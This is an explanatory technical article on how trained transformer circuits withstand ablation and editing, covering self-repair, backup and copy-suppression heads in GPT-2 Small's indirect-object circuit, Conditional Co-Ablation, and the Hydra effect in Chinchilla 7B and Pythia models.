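# Robustness of trained network circuits to ablation and editing

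## What ablation and editing measure

Ablation means replacing the output of one part of a trained network while the network runs, in order to learn what that part does. If a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" when the part works normally, but fails to do so when the part's output is replaced, then the part was involved in producing the answer. Editing permanently changes some of the network's weights, usually to alter one fact or one behaviour. Both methods rely on visible damage, but the damage is often much less visible than expected. The network can lose a part that contributed heavily to an answer and still give the same answer, with a slightly lower score.

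Ablation comes from lesion studies in neuroscience, where for over two hundred years experimenters have removed tissue to find out what it does. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, applied the method to a small network that steered a robot's metal loop along a bent wire. They divided the neurons of the second-to-last layer into ten groups and set the weights and biases of one group at a time to zero. Each removal pushed the robot's motion in a consistent direction, but none wholly abolished a movement. The study was small (24 test images, five trained networks) and its comparison with the brain is loose, but it showed the difficulty that researchers later ran into with language models. The groups had identifiable functions, but the network could still partly perform those functions after the groups were removed.

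### Inside a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

Each position in the text has its own vector, a long list of numbers, which starts out as a representation of the token at that position. Every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step for one layer as

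stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The attention output is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads. Each head collects information from the current and earlier positions and adds it at the current one. Information moves between positions only through these heads. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on a single position and passes its vector through a large set of neurons.

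Since each layer adds to the stream, the final vector is the sum of the original token representation and the contributions of every head and MLP layer. A normalisation step divides this vector by a measure of its overall size (in the common variant RMSNorm, the square root of the mean squared entry) and multiplies the result by learned constants. A matrix called the unembedding then converts it into logits. With the divisor held fixed, both steps are linear, so the logit of any token splits into one contribution per component plus a constant. For example, if three components contribute 1.5, 0.5 and −0.3 to the logit of "Rome", the logit is 1.7, ignoring the constant. In practice, the divisor depends on the whole stream, so removing one component can rescale the contributions of all the others.

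Here, a component is any part of a network that a researcher can alter separately, such as a layer, a head, a neuron, a direction in activation space or a single weight. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identified function. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) also include the connections between components, which makes a circuit a subgraph of the network's whole computation. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains. If it does, the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, but researchers seldom claim to have found the smallest sufficient set.

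### Zero, mean and resample ablation

An attention head always outputs some vector, so removing the head means replacing that vector with another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual choices. Zero ablation inserts a vector of zeros. Mean ablation inserts the head's average output over a dataset. Resample ablation inserts the head's output on another input. For example, a researcher can store the head's output on "The Louvre is in" and insert it during a run on "The Colosseum is in".

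Zero, mean and resample ablation remove different amounts. Suppose a head raises the logit of "the" by 2.5 on the current prompt, by 2.0 on average and by 1.7 on the substitute prompt. Zero ablation removes 2.5, mean ablation 0.5 and resample ablation 0.8. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) therefore treats all three as points on one scale, with a dose that depends on the data.

Zero ablation is the simplest method and probably the least trustworthy, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found a head in the small model Pythia-160M for which zero ablation could raise the logit of the correct token even where the head had been helping that token. The head was in the last attention layer, with only the normalisation step after it, so the gain came from rescaling. Replacing activations with averages has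 a similar problem. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) repeats an argument by Chan and colleagues that zeros and averages both take a model too far from activations that could occur.

Resample ablation at least inserts a vector that the component has produced on another input, though the combination of that vector with the rest of the run may still be one that no input could produce. It also has a narrower scope, because it detects only components whose outputs differ between the two prompts. If the prompts are questions about which country Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead, the experiment can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but it will miss any component that encodes only that the answer should be a country. The effect of a single substitution also varies considerably with the alternative prompt used, so McGrath and colleagues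 averaged over replacements from 15 of them.

### Ablation, edits, training and lesions

An ablation does not change the weights, and its effect ends with the run. Only later components in that run can respond, and they do so because their input has changed.

An edit changes the weights for every later input, including inputs the editor never considered, so tests need to check both whether the intended behaviour changed and whether anything else did. A successful edit shows that the altered weights can control the behaviour, but does not by itself show that the behaviour resided there beforehand. Setting a group of neurons' weights and biases to zero, as Lillian and colleagues did, is an edit that gives the same result on every input as an ablation that zeroes the group's output at run time.

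Further training is a different kind of disturbance, since it can adjust weights anywhere in the network and so rebuild a lost function in a new place. This difference can reverse a study's conclusions. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) cites earlier work on methods that rank input features by importance, in which removing the top features and then retraining the model changed how the methods ranked against each other. The paper adds its own case, from networks that label each element of a sequence and compute their normalisation statistics over the whole sequence. Those statistics carry information between positions. Ablating a component also cuts this path, so the loss attributed to the component includes the loss from cutting the path. The resulting estimate of the component's contribution differs by roughly a factor of ten from the estimate obtained by retraining without it.

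A lesion or a gene knockout also differs from ablating a network, because the organism keeps living, and often developing, after the damage. Its surviving cells have time to change, while the remaining heads of an ablated transformer can respond only within a single forward pass, with fixed weights.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

The total effect of an ablation is the change in the model's output when researchers replace a component's output and let everything downstream recompute. The direct effect is the change when they make the same replacement but hold every other component at its original output. In a transformer, measuring the direct effect takes no second run, because multiplying a head's output by the correct token's row of the unembedding, with the normalisation divisor fixed, gives the head's direct contribution to that token's logit.

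One would expect the total effect to be the larger of the two. An ablation takes away the head's own contribution and may also break later components that depended on it. McGrath and colleagues found the opposite for most prompts and layers of the model they studied, and the shortfall needed a name. Rushing and Nanda define it as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect

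In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the "Rome" example above, removing the component worth 0.5 should lower the logit from 1.7 to 1.2. If it falls only to 1.5, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3, whether by contributing more, by subtracting less or through a smaller divisor.

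The calculation assumes that the replacement contributes nothing to the correct token, which is roughly true when the replacement comes from unrelated text. If it still contributes 0.1, the direct effect has changed by only −0.4, and the same fall of 0.2 implies self-repair of 0.2. The self-repair estimate can exceed the original direct effect, in which case the model does better without the head. For a head that was helping, a negative estimate means that later components got worse, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

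A more serious limitation is that the definition covers only what a component adds directly to the output. A head in an early layer may affect the output only by passing information to later heads. Its direct effect is then close to zero even though its total effect is large, and self-repair as defined does not measure whether other components could have supplied the same information.

A small logit change also does not prove that a function survived the ablation. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which an input u sets a component x = u, and the output is y = x + f(x, u). Ablating x has zero total effect on y under two choices of f. If f = −x, a later part of the model cancels x, and y is 0 with or without the ablation. If f is normally 0 but becomes u when x departs from its usual value, y is u in both conditions. In the cancelling version, x never affected the output,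 so there was no function to preserve.

### Removing two components

Suppose two components, A and B, each have activation 1 and feed a network whose output is 1. Three simple rules give that output: min(1, A + B), where either component suffices; A × B, where both are needed; and (A + B)/2, where each contributes half. The interaction score is the effect of removing both components together minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

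| How A and B combine | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices: min(1, A + B) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Both needed: A × B | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| They add: (A + B)/2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues call these arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates. Real components rarely give such round values. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, tested 36 pairs of heads in a circuit of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, where one head in each pair supplies information that the other uses. Under the table's sign convention, all 36 scores were positive, from 0.004 to 0.503, which puts the pairs somewhere between adding their effects and needing each other. Several papers count a drop in performance as a positive number, which reverses the sign of the score.

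If we add a component C that also has activation 1 but no influence on the output, removing either B or C alone changes nothing under the first rule. Slightly changing B's activation also has no effect, just as with C, because A + B is 2 and the output stops rising at 1. Any measurement made on B alone in the intact network therefore gives the same result as it would for C, even though B is a complete backup for A and C does nothing. If we remove A first, removing B eliminates the output, while removing C still changes nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that there are networks in which a fully backed-up component and an irrelevant one have identical activations, gradients and single-removal effects, so no score computed from those quantities can distinguish them.

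Standard circuit searches therefore leave out spares. When two parallel paths each suffice, a search for the smallest set of components that preserves the behaviour keeps one path and discards the other. For such cases, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting from a run on a corrupted input and restoring components one at a time. If either A or B is enough, restoring either one brings the output back, so the search finds both. But this method misses components that are needed together, since restoring A alone does nothing while B is still corrupted, so Chen and colleagues run both kinds of search and compare the results.

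Testing pairs of components can also miss redundancy. If any one of three components suffices, removing one or two of them leaves the output at 1, so all the pairwise scores are 0 and only removing all three reveals it. GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and larger models have far more. As a shortcut, Gong and colleagues propose first removing a known set of components, then measuring how much each remaining candidate's effect grows. They show that the change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the removed set, from pairs upwards. The method takes two extra runs per candidate, but it requires knowing which set to remove.

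Interaction scores also depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one right and one wrong, and two heads each add 2 to the logit gap between them. Their effects on the gap add exactly, so the score is 0. On the probability scale, the right token has 0.98 with both heads, 0.88 with one and 0.50 with neither. Removing either head alone lowers the probability by about 0.10 and removing both lowers it by 0.48, so the score is −0.28. This looks like backup between the heads, but it comes only from the curve of the softmax. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a related result, that the interaction between one component and the rest of the model is zero when everything downstream is linear, up to a constant, over the range that the experiment covers.

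### Why a function survives

Redundancy is the simplest explanation. Two or more components can do the same job, so any one of them suffices. Redundancy is easy to confuse with degeneracy, in which components with different structures do the same job under some conditions and different jobs under others. The term is common in biology. Some families of yeast genes, for example, encode proteins that have distinct roles but can replace one another when one is missing. In a network, components A and B might follow the rule min(1, A + B) on one kind of prompt, while only A matters on another. A researcher who tested only the first kind would call B a spare copy of A. Researchers can distinguish redundancy from degeneracy only by comparing different inputs, so the narrow prompts that make circuits easier to find also make this mistake easier to make.

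When a network compensates within one forward pass, the ablation changes the input to a later component, which then produces a different output. This change disappears when the ablation ends. Redundancy and degeneracy are lasting properties of what components can do, and redundancy does not require any component to change its output. In the toy case, B has activation 1 throughout, and removing A is harmless because the output was already at its ceiling. Another network might keep B near zero until A is removed. Both networks give an interaction score of −1. To tell them apart, researchers have to record B's output before and after removing A, or hold B at its intact value during the ablation and see whether the repair disappears.

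Recovery through learning requires changing the weights, so it cannot explain anything that happens within a single run of the model. It can restore a function for which the model had no backup. If a model fails immediately after an edit but succeeds after further training, it had no working backup when it was edited, even if it has one now.

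## Backup heads in a GPT-2 Small circuit

GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identifies which of these heads the model uses to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right completion is "Mary", the indirect object. The subject, "John", appears twice, so a model can solve the task by finding the name that appears only once.

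The researchers generated test sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its margin, the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Across 100,000 sentences, the margin averaged 3.56, and the model gave the indirect object the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

Three heads write most of the answer, but removing all three lowered the margin by only 5%. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) call this the first known example of self-repair.

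### How the circuit finds "Mary"

At each position, a head assigns attention weights to the current and earlier positions. The weights add up to 1 and set how much the head copies from each position. They depend on how well the current position's query vector matches the key vectors at all of these positions. A head in an earlier layer can therefore redirect a later head's attention by changing the later head's query.

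In the example, duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and add a signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads add a similar signal, but they depend on previous token heads, which copy information about the first "John" one position forward, to "went". At the second "John", the induction heads then attend to "went" because its key now matches their query.

At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend mainly to the second "John". They read the repetition signal and add a vector that changes the queries of the name mover heads. The name movers then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and raise the logit of the name they attend to. Two negative name mover heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Another eight heads, the backup name movers, contribute little in the intact model.

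In the table, the first number of each head is its layer and the second its place in that layer, both counted from 0.

| Class | Heads | Position | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | Copies the name one position forward |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | Signals the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | Signals the repetition |
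| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | Raises "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | "to" | Varies | Small while the name movers work |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on a test sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a matching sentence that had three unrelated names, none repeated. They held every other head at its original value, so the replacement could reach only a chosen target, such as the final logits or the name movers' queries. A large fall in the margin meant that the head mattered to that target. MLP layers were not held fixed, so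 a "direct" path in this study may run through one.

The S-inhibition heads pass on both which name is repeated and where it first appeared. To separate the two, the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Inverting the position information lowered the margin from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Inverting only the name's identity lowered the margin to 1.77.

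Later studies largely support these roles. *MURANO* (2026) measured average attention to the indirect object of 0.81 for head 9.9, 0.74 for 9.6 and 0.46 for 10.0, though its test of the S-inhibition heads succeeded for only two of these three. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which breaks the weights into simpler parts, found that head 3.0 signals the repetition and that 8.6 changes where 9.6 attends. One part of 9.6 favours female names over male ones, which helps with Mary and John but would not help with two women's names.

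The circuit covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers intact in their main experiments. When they ablated every MLP layer after the first, the margin fell to −1.1.

### Removing the name movers

Most classes in the circuit contain several heads that do similar work. To check for name movers they had missed, Wang and colleagues ablated all three known ones at once. They used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with three different names. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which is part of what the model needs for the task.

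The margin fell by 5%, or about 0.18. When the researchers repeated path patching on the damaged model, heads that had previously mattered little had the largest direct effects. The researchers kept the eight that changed the margin by more than 2% and did not already belong to another class, a choice they describe as arbitrary, and labelled them backup name movers.

Only four of the eight backup heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behaved much like name movers in the intact model. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attended equally to both names and raised the logits of both. Head 11.2 attended more to "John" and favoured it. Head 9.7 attended to the second "John" and lowered its logit, which widens the margin of "Mary" over "John" without copying "Mary". The group therefore looks more like a case of degeneracy than of redundancy, since heads that behaved differently in the intact model all supported the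 right answer once the name movers were ablated.

The negative heads changed as well. Both opposed the right answer less after the knockout, and 10.7 even began to raise the margin.

Other researchers have since repeated the knockout. Gong and colleagues, using zero ablation and a single sentence template, measured a fall of 0.28 from a margin of 2.57, or about 11%. *MURANO* used mean ablation and found no fall at all, with the margin moving from 3.484 to 3.520. The size of the loss evidently depends on the prompts and on what replaces the heads' output. In each case it is far smaller than one would expect from the name movers' direct contribution, which Gong and colleagues put at 2.52. They also measured how the direct contributions of the other heads changed:

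| Heads | Direct contribution to the margin, intact | After removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

By the earlier definition, self-repair of the margin is −0.28 − (−2.52) = 2.24, so later parts of the network made up for almost nine tenths of the drop. The eight documented backups contributed about 1.1 of this, and about as much came from the other 133 heads, which include the two negative heads. The usual account, in which backup heads take over from the name movers, therefore explains only about half of the self-repair.

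Removing the backups alone lowered the margin by 0.30, and removing them together with the name movers lowered it by 1.30. The interaction score between the two groups is therefore −1.30 − (−0.28 − 0.30) = −0.72. A negative score is expected when either group can partly compensate for the loss of the other. *ObserverBench* (2026) and *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reproduced this backup behaviour by ablating the same published groups.

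Even so, after Gong and colleagues removed all eleven heads, the margin was still 1.27, about half the original, and the model preferred the right name in 71% of sentences. Other components must also contribute a good deal to the answer.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. They write M for the whole model, C for the circuit, and F for the average margin when everything outside a given set of heads is mean-ablated.

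The first, faithfulness, is the usual check for sufficiency and requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. For the 26-head circuit, the difference was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's margin.

Faithfulness alone cannot detect a missing backup. The researchers also tried a simpler circuit with no backup or negative heads, and its difference from the model was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. But if one removes the name movers from both the simpler circuit and the whole model, the model still gives the right answer because its backups respond, while the simpler circuit's margin collapses because it has none.

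Completeness is the test that catches this. For every possible subset K of the circuit's heads, removing K should have a similar result in the circuit and in the model:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could only sample them. When they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, the full circuit stayed close to the model. They then built subsets one head at a time, choosing heads that had large effects on the circuit. Some of these subsets produced differences between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original margin. One contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, and the researchers could not explain why that combination produced such a large difference.

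The circuit is therefore incomplete by the researchers' own criterion. Adding the backup heads fixed the known failure, but each added head creates new combinations to test, and any of these may expose further heads that respond only after damage.

Minimality is meant to keep irrelevant heads out. A simple rule that every head must matter when removed alone would exclude the backups. The test instead requires that for each head v, there is some set K whose prior removal makes v matter:

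|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| should be large

All 26 heads passed the test, but it required only a small effect. With the other name movers, backups and negative heads removed, removing backup 9.0 lowered the margin only from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1% of the original margin. Removing backup 11.2 had a larger effect in its test, lowering the margin from 1.37 to 0.95. Because the test uses the absolute difference, a head can also pass by making performance worse. For example, with the other two name movers removed from the circuit, removing 9.6 raised the margin from 1.91 to 2.11.

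### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues guessed that the model has heads that oppose the right answer because they limit the penalty for confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues studied one of these heads, 10.7, on ordinary text and found a more general function, which they call copy suppression.

Given the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model raise the logit of "love" because they tend to predict words that have already appeared. When the residual stream at the last position already predicts "love", head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". This usually improves the model's predictions on ordinary text. In the indirect-object task, however, the name movers copy the correct word, so the same operation lowers the correct answer's logit, though not enough to change the model's top prediction.

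Copy suppression produces self-repair without any head taking on a new function. Suppose the name movers add 2.5 to the logit of "Mary", and a negative head subtracts 1.0 in response. When the name movers are ablated, the negative head has less to suppress and subtracts only 0.2. The logit falls by 1.7 instead of 2.5, so self-repair is 0.8. Head 10.7 can respond only to the name movers in layer 9, because the third name mover, 10.0, is in the same layer as 10.7. Head 11.10 is in a later layer and can respond to all three.

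McDougall and colleagues tested this account partly by analyzing the model's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token made head 10.7 suppress it, placing it among the ten tokens whose logits fell most. For 95.7% of tokens, when the residual stream predicted a token, the head matched it most strongly with an earlier occurrence of the same token. These calculations use simplified inputs, so the researchers also ran the model on web text with an ablation that removed everything the head did except copy suppression. This ablation preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output distribution.

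To measure how much copy suppression contributes to self-repair, they returned to the indirect-object task and ablated the name movers. For each later head, they recorded its contribution to the margin before and after the ablation. They then divided that head's change by the sum of the changes across all later heads:

share of self-repair = change in one head's contribution / total change in later heads' contributions

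The two negative heads together accounted for 39%. Almost all of that was copy suppression, since the name movers controlled how strongly these heads acted in this task. *Mechanistic Tomography* also points to the importance of negative heads, ranking their interaction with name movers above the others it tested across 240 combinations of ablated heads.

When the name movers copy "Mary", the backup heads attend less to "Mary" and the negative heads attend more to it. Removing the name movers reverses both responses, so the backup heads copy "Mary" more and the negative heads suppress it less.

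It is still unclear what the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues edited the signal reaching later heads' queries, removing only the part of the name movers' output that raises the logit of "Mary". Most backup heads behaved much as before, so the information that suppresses them must lie mainly in some other part of that output. Even for the negative heads, the part that raises "Mary" explained only some of the response.

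Negative heads can also compensate for each other. Ablating 10.7 leaves the token it would have suppressed strongly predicted, and 11.10 then suppresses that token more. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* found that seven other heads in the circuit also opposed the name movers' signal before any ablation.

### Conditional Co-Ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backups because they happened to ablate all the name movers together. Gong and colleagues' method, Conditional Co-Ablation, searches for backups systematically. It ranks the remaining heads by how much their ablation effects grow once a known set, such as the three name movers, has been ablated. The researcher then adds the highest-ranked heads to the circuit.

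The size of an effect has to reflect changes in all possible tokens, since a backup might alter the output in ways that the margin misses. Gong and colleagues use the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If ablating a head lowers the logit of "Mary" by 1 and leaves "John" unchanged, the weighted average change is −0.8 and the variance is

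0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

If the same ablation lowers "Mary" by 3 once the name movers are removed, the variance is nine times as large, or 1.44. The head's score is then 1.44 − 0.16 = 1.28. An ablation that lowered both logits equally would score 0, as it should, because shifting all logits by the same amount doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the 141 heads other than the name movers, treating the eight documented backups as the right answers. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.941, compared with 0.5 by chance. The best standard method they tried on the intact model scored 0.665. Ranking heads by their effects after the name movers were removed, without subtracting their original effects, scored 0.758. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave a score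 of only about 0.40, so the result depends on removing the name movers specifically.

The score of 0.941 is for the whole ranking, which was less accurate at the top. Only four of the eight documented backups were among the first eight heads, and six were among the first 20. Some of the apparent errors may be real backups that Wang and colleagues excluded with their cutoff.

This test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers and seeing which heads then mattered. To reduce this circularity, Gong and colleagues built a second reference list without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the indirect object and can copy names but contribute little in the intact model, and found five, three of which were documented backups. The method ranked these five highly, with a score of 0.983.

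The second list also shows that these backups can be detected in the intact model if one knows what to look for. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the indirect object from the final position scored 0.96 on the eight documented backups. Ranking them by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers scored 0.93. These results are consistent with Gong and colleagues' proof that a backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head, because the proof concerns a completely inactive backup and measurements of each component in isolation. The real backups already contribute a little and resemble the name movers in other ways.

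To check whether the backups cause the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight documented backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Holding the method's own top eight heads instead lowered the margin by 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 for random sets of eight, though the random results varied widely.

They then added the top eight heads to a circuit that lacked backups. They measured incompleteness as the difference between how much the circuit's margin fell when the name movers were removed and how much the whole model's did. Adding the eight heads reduced incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit. Adding eight heads chosen only for their large effects after the removal reduced it further, to 0.18, even though only one of them was a documented backup. A circuit can therefore match the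 model's response to one knockout while containing the wrong heads.

A comparison of knockouts modestly supported the method's choice of heads. Removing the eight heads selected by the method together with the name movers produced margins that differed from those of the documented knockout by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.24 for random heads.

Gong and colleagues next tested the ranking against direct measurements of repair, using four classes of heads and three prompt forms for each. In each of the 12 cases, they removed one class and, on prompts held out from the scoring, measured how much repair was lost when they prevented each remaining head from responding. Heads with higher scores tended to account for more of the repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123, so the score is a weak predictor of how much any individual head will contribute.

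Their eight models outside GPT-2 ranged from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B and came from six families. None has documented backups for the indirect-object task, so the researchers gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how well it predicted the second copy. They removed the four strongest induction heads, then ten more that the method selected. Removing all fourteen did between 1.9 and 22.5 times as much damage as removing the same four plus ten random heads.

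Random heads are an easy comparison for this task, since most have little to do with copying sequences. Removing the heads chosen by Conditional Co-Ablation did more damage than removing the model's next ten induction heads in five of the eight models. Averaged over model families, removing its chosen heads did 6.70 times the damage of removing random heads, compared with 6.86 times for a gradient-based method applied to the intact model. The eight-model test shows that Conditional Co-Ablation finds useful heads in other architectures, but it gives little evidence that those heads were dormant backups or that finding them required removing the known heads first.

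### What one small model can show

In GPT-2 Small, a head can contribute more than the small effect of ablating it suggests. The model is small enough for researchers to test every head and repeat the measurements. One model is enough to show that this happens, but not how common backup heads are or whether the same kinds of heads act as backups in other models.

The circuit describes a narrow set of sentences, even within GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence that mentioned the indirect object again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the clause in which John gives her something. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned the subject. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy on its own indirect-object prompts, although its scoring may be stricter than a comparison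 between the two names.

Evidence from other models is stronger for suppression than for specific backup heads. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, Wang and colleagues found a small set of heads with strong direct effects on the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names. Using a test for copy suppression in the same model, McDougall and colleagues identified two of the three heads that most opposed the right answer. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports heads that suppress the repeated name in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The repeated name is the wrong answer, so these heads help with the task, whereas heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 Small hinder it. Compensation also occurs in much larger models, though researchers have mostly measured it there for whole layers.

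The circuit also doesn't show why backup heads form. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so trains the network to work without them. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for at least one source of self-repair. Dropout may still have produced the eight backup heads, since those heads respond to the name movers through a different mechanism.

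## Compensation in Chinchilla 7B and the Pythia models

The backup heads had been found in one small model, GPT-2 Small, on one kind of sentence. Two later studies looked for compensation more widely. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several models on ordinary text. In both studies, later parts of the network often made up for much of the lost effect. Rushing and Nanda also traced some of this repair to the final normalisation step, which can restore part of a logit without any head or neuron changing its output.

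### Two measures of importance

Chinchilla 7B has the same architecture and training method as Chinchilla, a language model DeepMind described in 2022. It has 32 layers, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. McGrath and colleagues gave it 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, an existing collection of factual statements built for testing model edits. A typical prompt is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". For each prompt, they tracked the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token relative to the average logit over the vocabulary.

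They measured each layer's importance by its direct effect, which they calculated by unembedding the layer's output, and by its total effect, which they averaged over resample ablations with 15 other prompts.

The total effect was usually the smaller of the two measures, although it should equal the other for a layer whose output no later layer uses and exceed it for any other layer. The two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

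Some of this disagreement is expected. Early layers have almost no direct effect on the answer but large total effects, because they act through later layers. The last few layers have little after them to act through, so their total effects are almost entirely direct. The unexpected results came from the layers in between, which contributed strongly to the answer even though ablating them often did little damage.

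### The Hydra effect

To find what compensated for the ablated layer, the researchers computed every layer's direct effect in the intact model, ablated one layer, and recomputed the direct effects. Layers before the ablated one cannot change. If a later layer's direct effect changes, that layer is responding to the ablation.

In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, which had been raising the logit of the top token. Its contribution fell to about zero on average over the 15 replacements, though it varied a good deal between them. Attention layer 20 then contributed substantially more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They acknowledge that the name is loose, because the compensation is usually incomplete.

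Attention layer 20 compensated by adding more to the logit of the top token, and the late MLP layers compensated too. In the intact model, many of these MLP layers lower that logit, which the researchers call erasure. After the ablation they lowered it by less, much as the copy suppression heads do in GPT-2 Small.

There are two possible explanations for why only one attention layer responds. Later attention layers may not depend on the information that layer 18 supplies, or layer 20 may replace that information along with the missing logit contribution, so that the layers after it receive roughly what they would have received without the ablation. McGrath and colleagues point out that distinguishing between these explanations would require ablating several layers at once.

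DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B without dropout or any technique that skips whole layers at random, so the model had no training in working with parts switched off. It still compensated for missing layers, so the Hydra effect does not require dropout.

### How much of the loss returns

One example could be a curiosity, so the researchers repeated the procedure for every layer and every prompt. For each ablation, they added up the changes in all later layers:

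compensation = sum over later layers of (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

For each ablated layer, they then fitted a straight line relating the compensation on each prompt to the layer's original direct effect. The slope is the fraction of the lost effect that is restored, and the share of variance explained measures how consistent this fraction is across prompts. For example, if a layer's direct effects on three prompts are 1, 2 and 3 and the compensation is 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1, the line explains 100% of the variance but its slope is only 0.7.

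In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a layer that directly contributed 2.0 would lower the logit by only about 0.6. The slope of the fitted line was below 1 for every layer after layer 13, so compensation was usually incomplete. It was most predictable at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance.

The source of the compensation shifted with depth. After ablations in early layers, most of the change came from other attention layers. By layer 22, the MLP layers predicted the total response better than the attention layers did, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLP layers erasing less. The 92% figure is therefore poor evidence that one attention layer replaces another, although people sometimes call both mechanisms the "Hydra effect".

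These results matter for automated circuit searches, which often rank components by how much damage their ablation does. Such a ranking will undervalue the middle layers that contribute most directly to the answer, but it is still informative because some damage usually remains. McGrath and colleagues also ask whether to credit an answer to the layer that produced it in the intact model or to the layers that would have produced it if that layer were ablated.

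Their evidence comes from ablating whole layers of one model on one type of prompt. An attention layer contains many heads, so the experiment could not show whether the same heads compensate on different prompts.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda suspected that ablating an entire layer was too drastic and that ablating single heads might give cleaner results. They ran Pythia-1B, one of a family of open models built for research, on 1 million tokens of The Pile, the text collection used to train it. At each position, they compared each head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token with the change in that logit when they resample-ablated the head.

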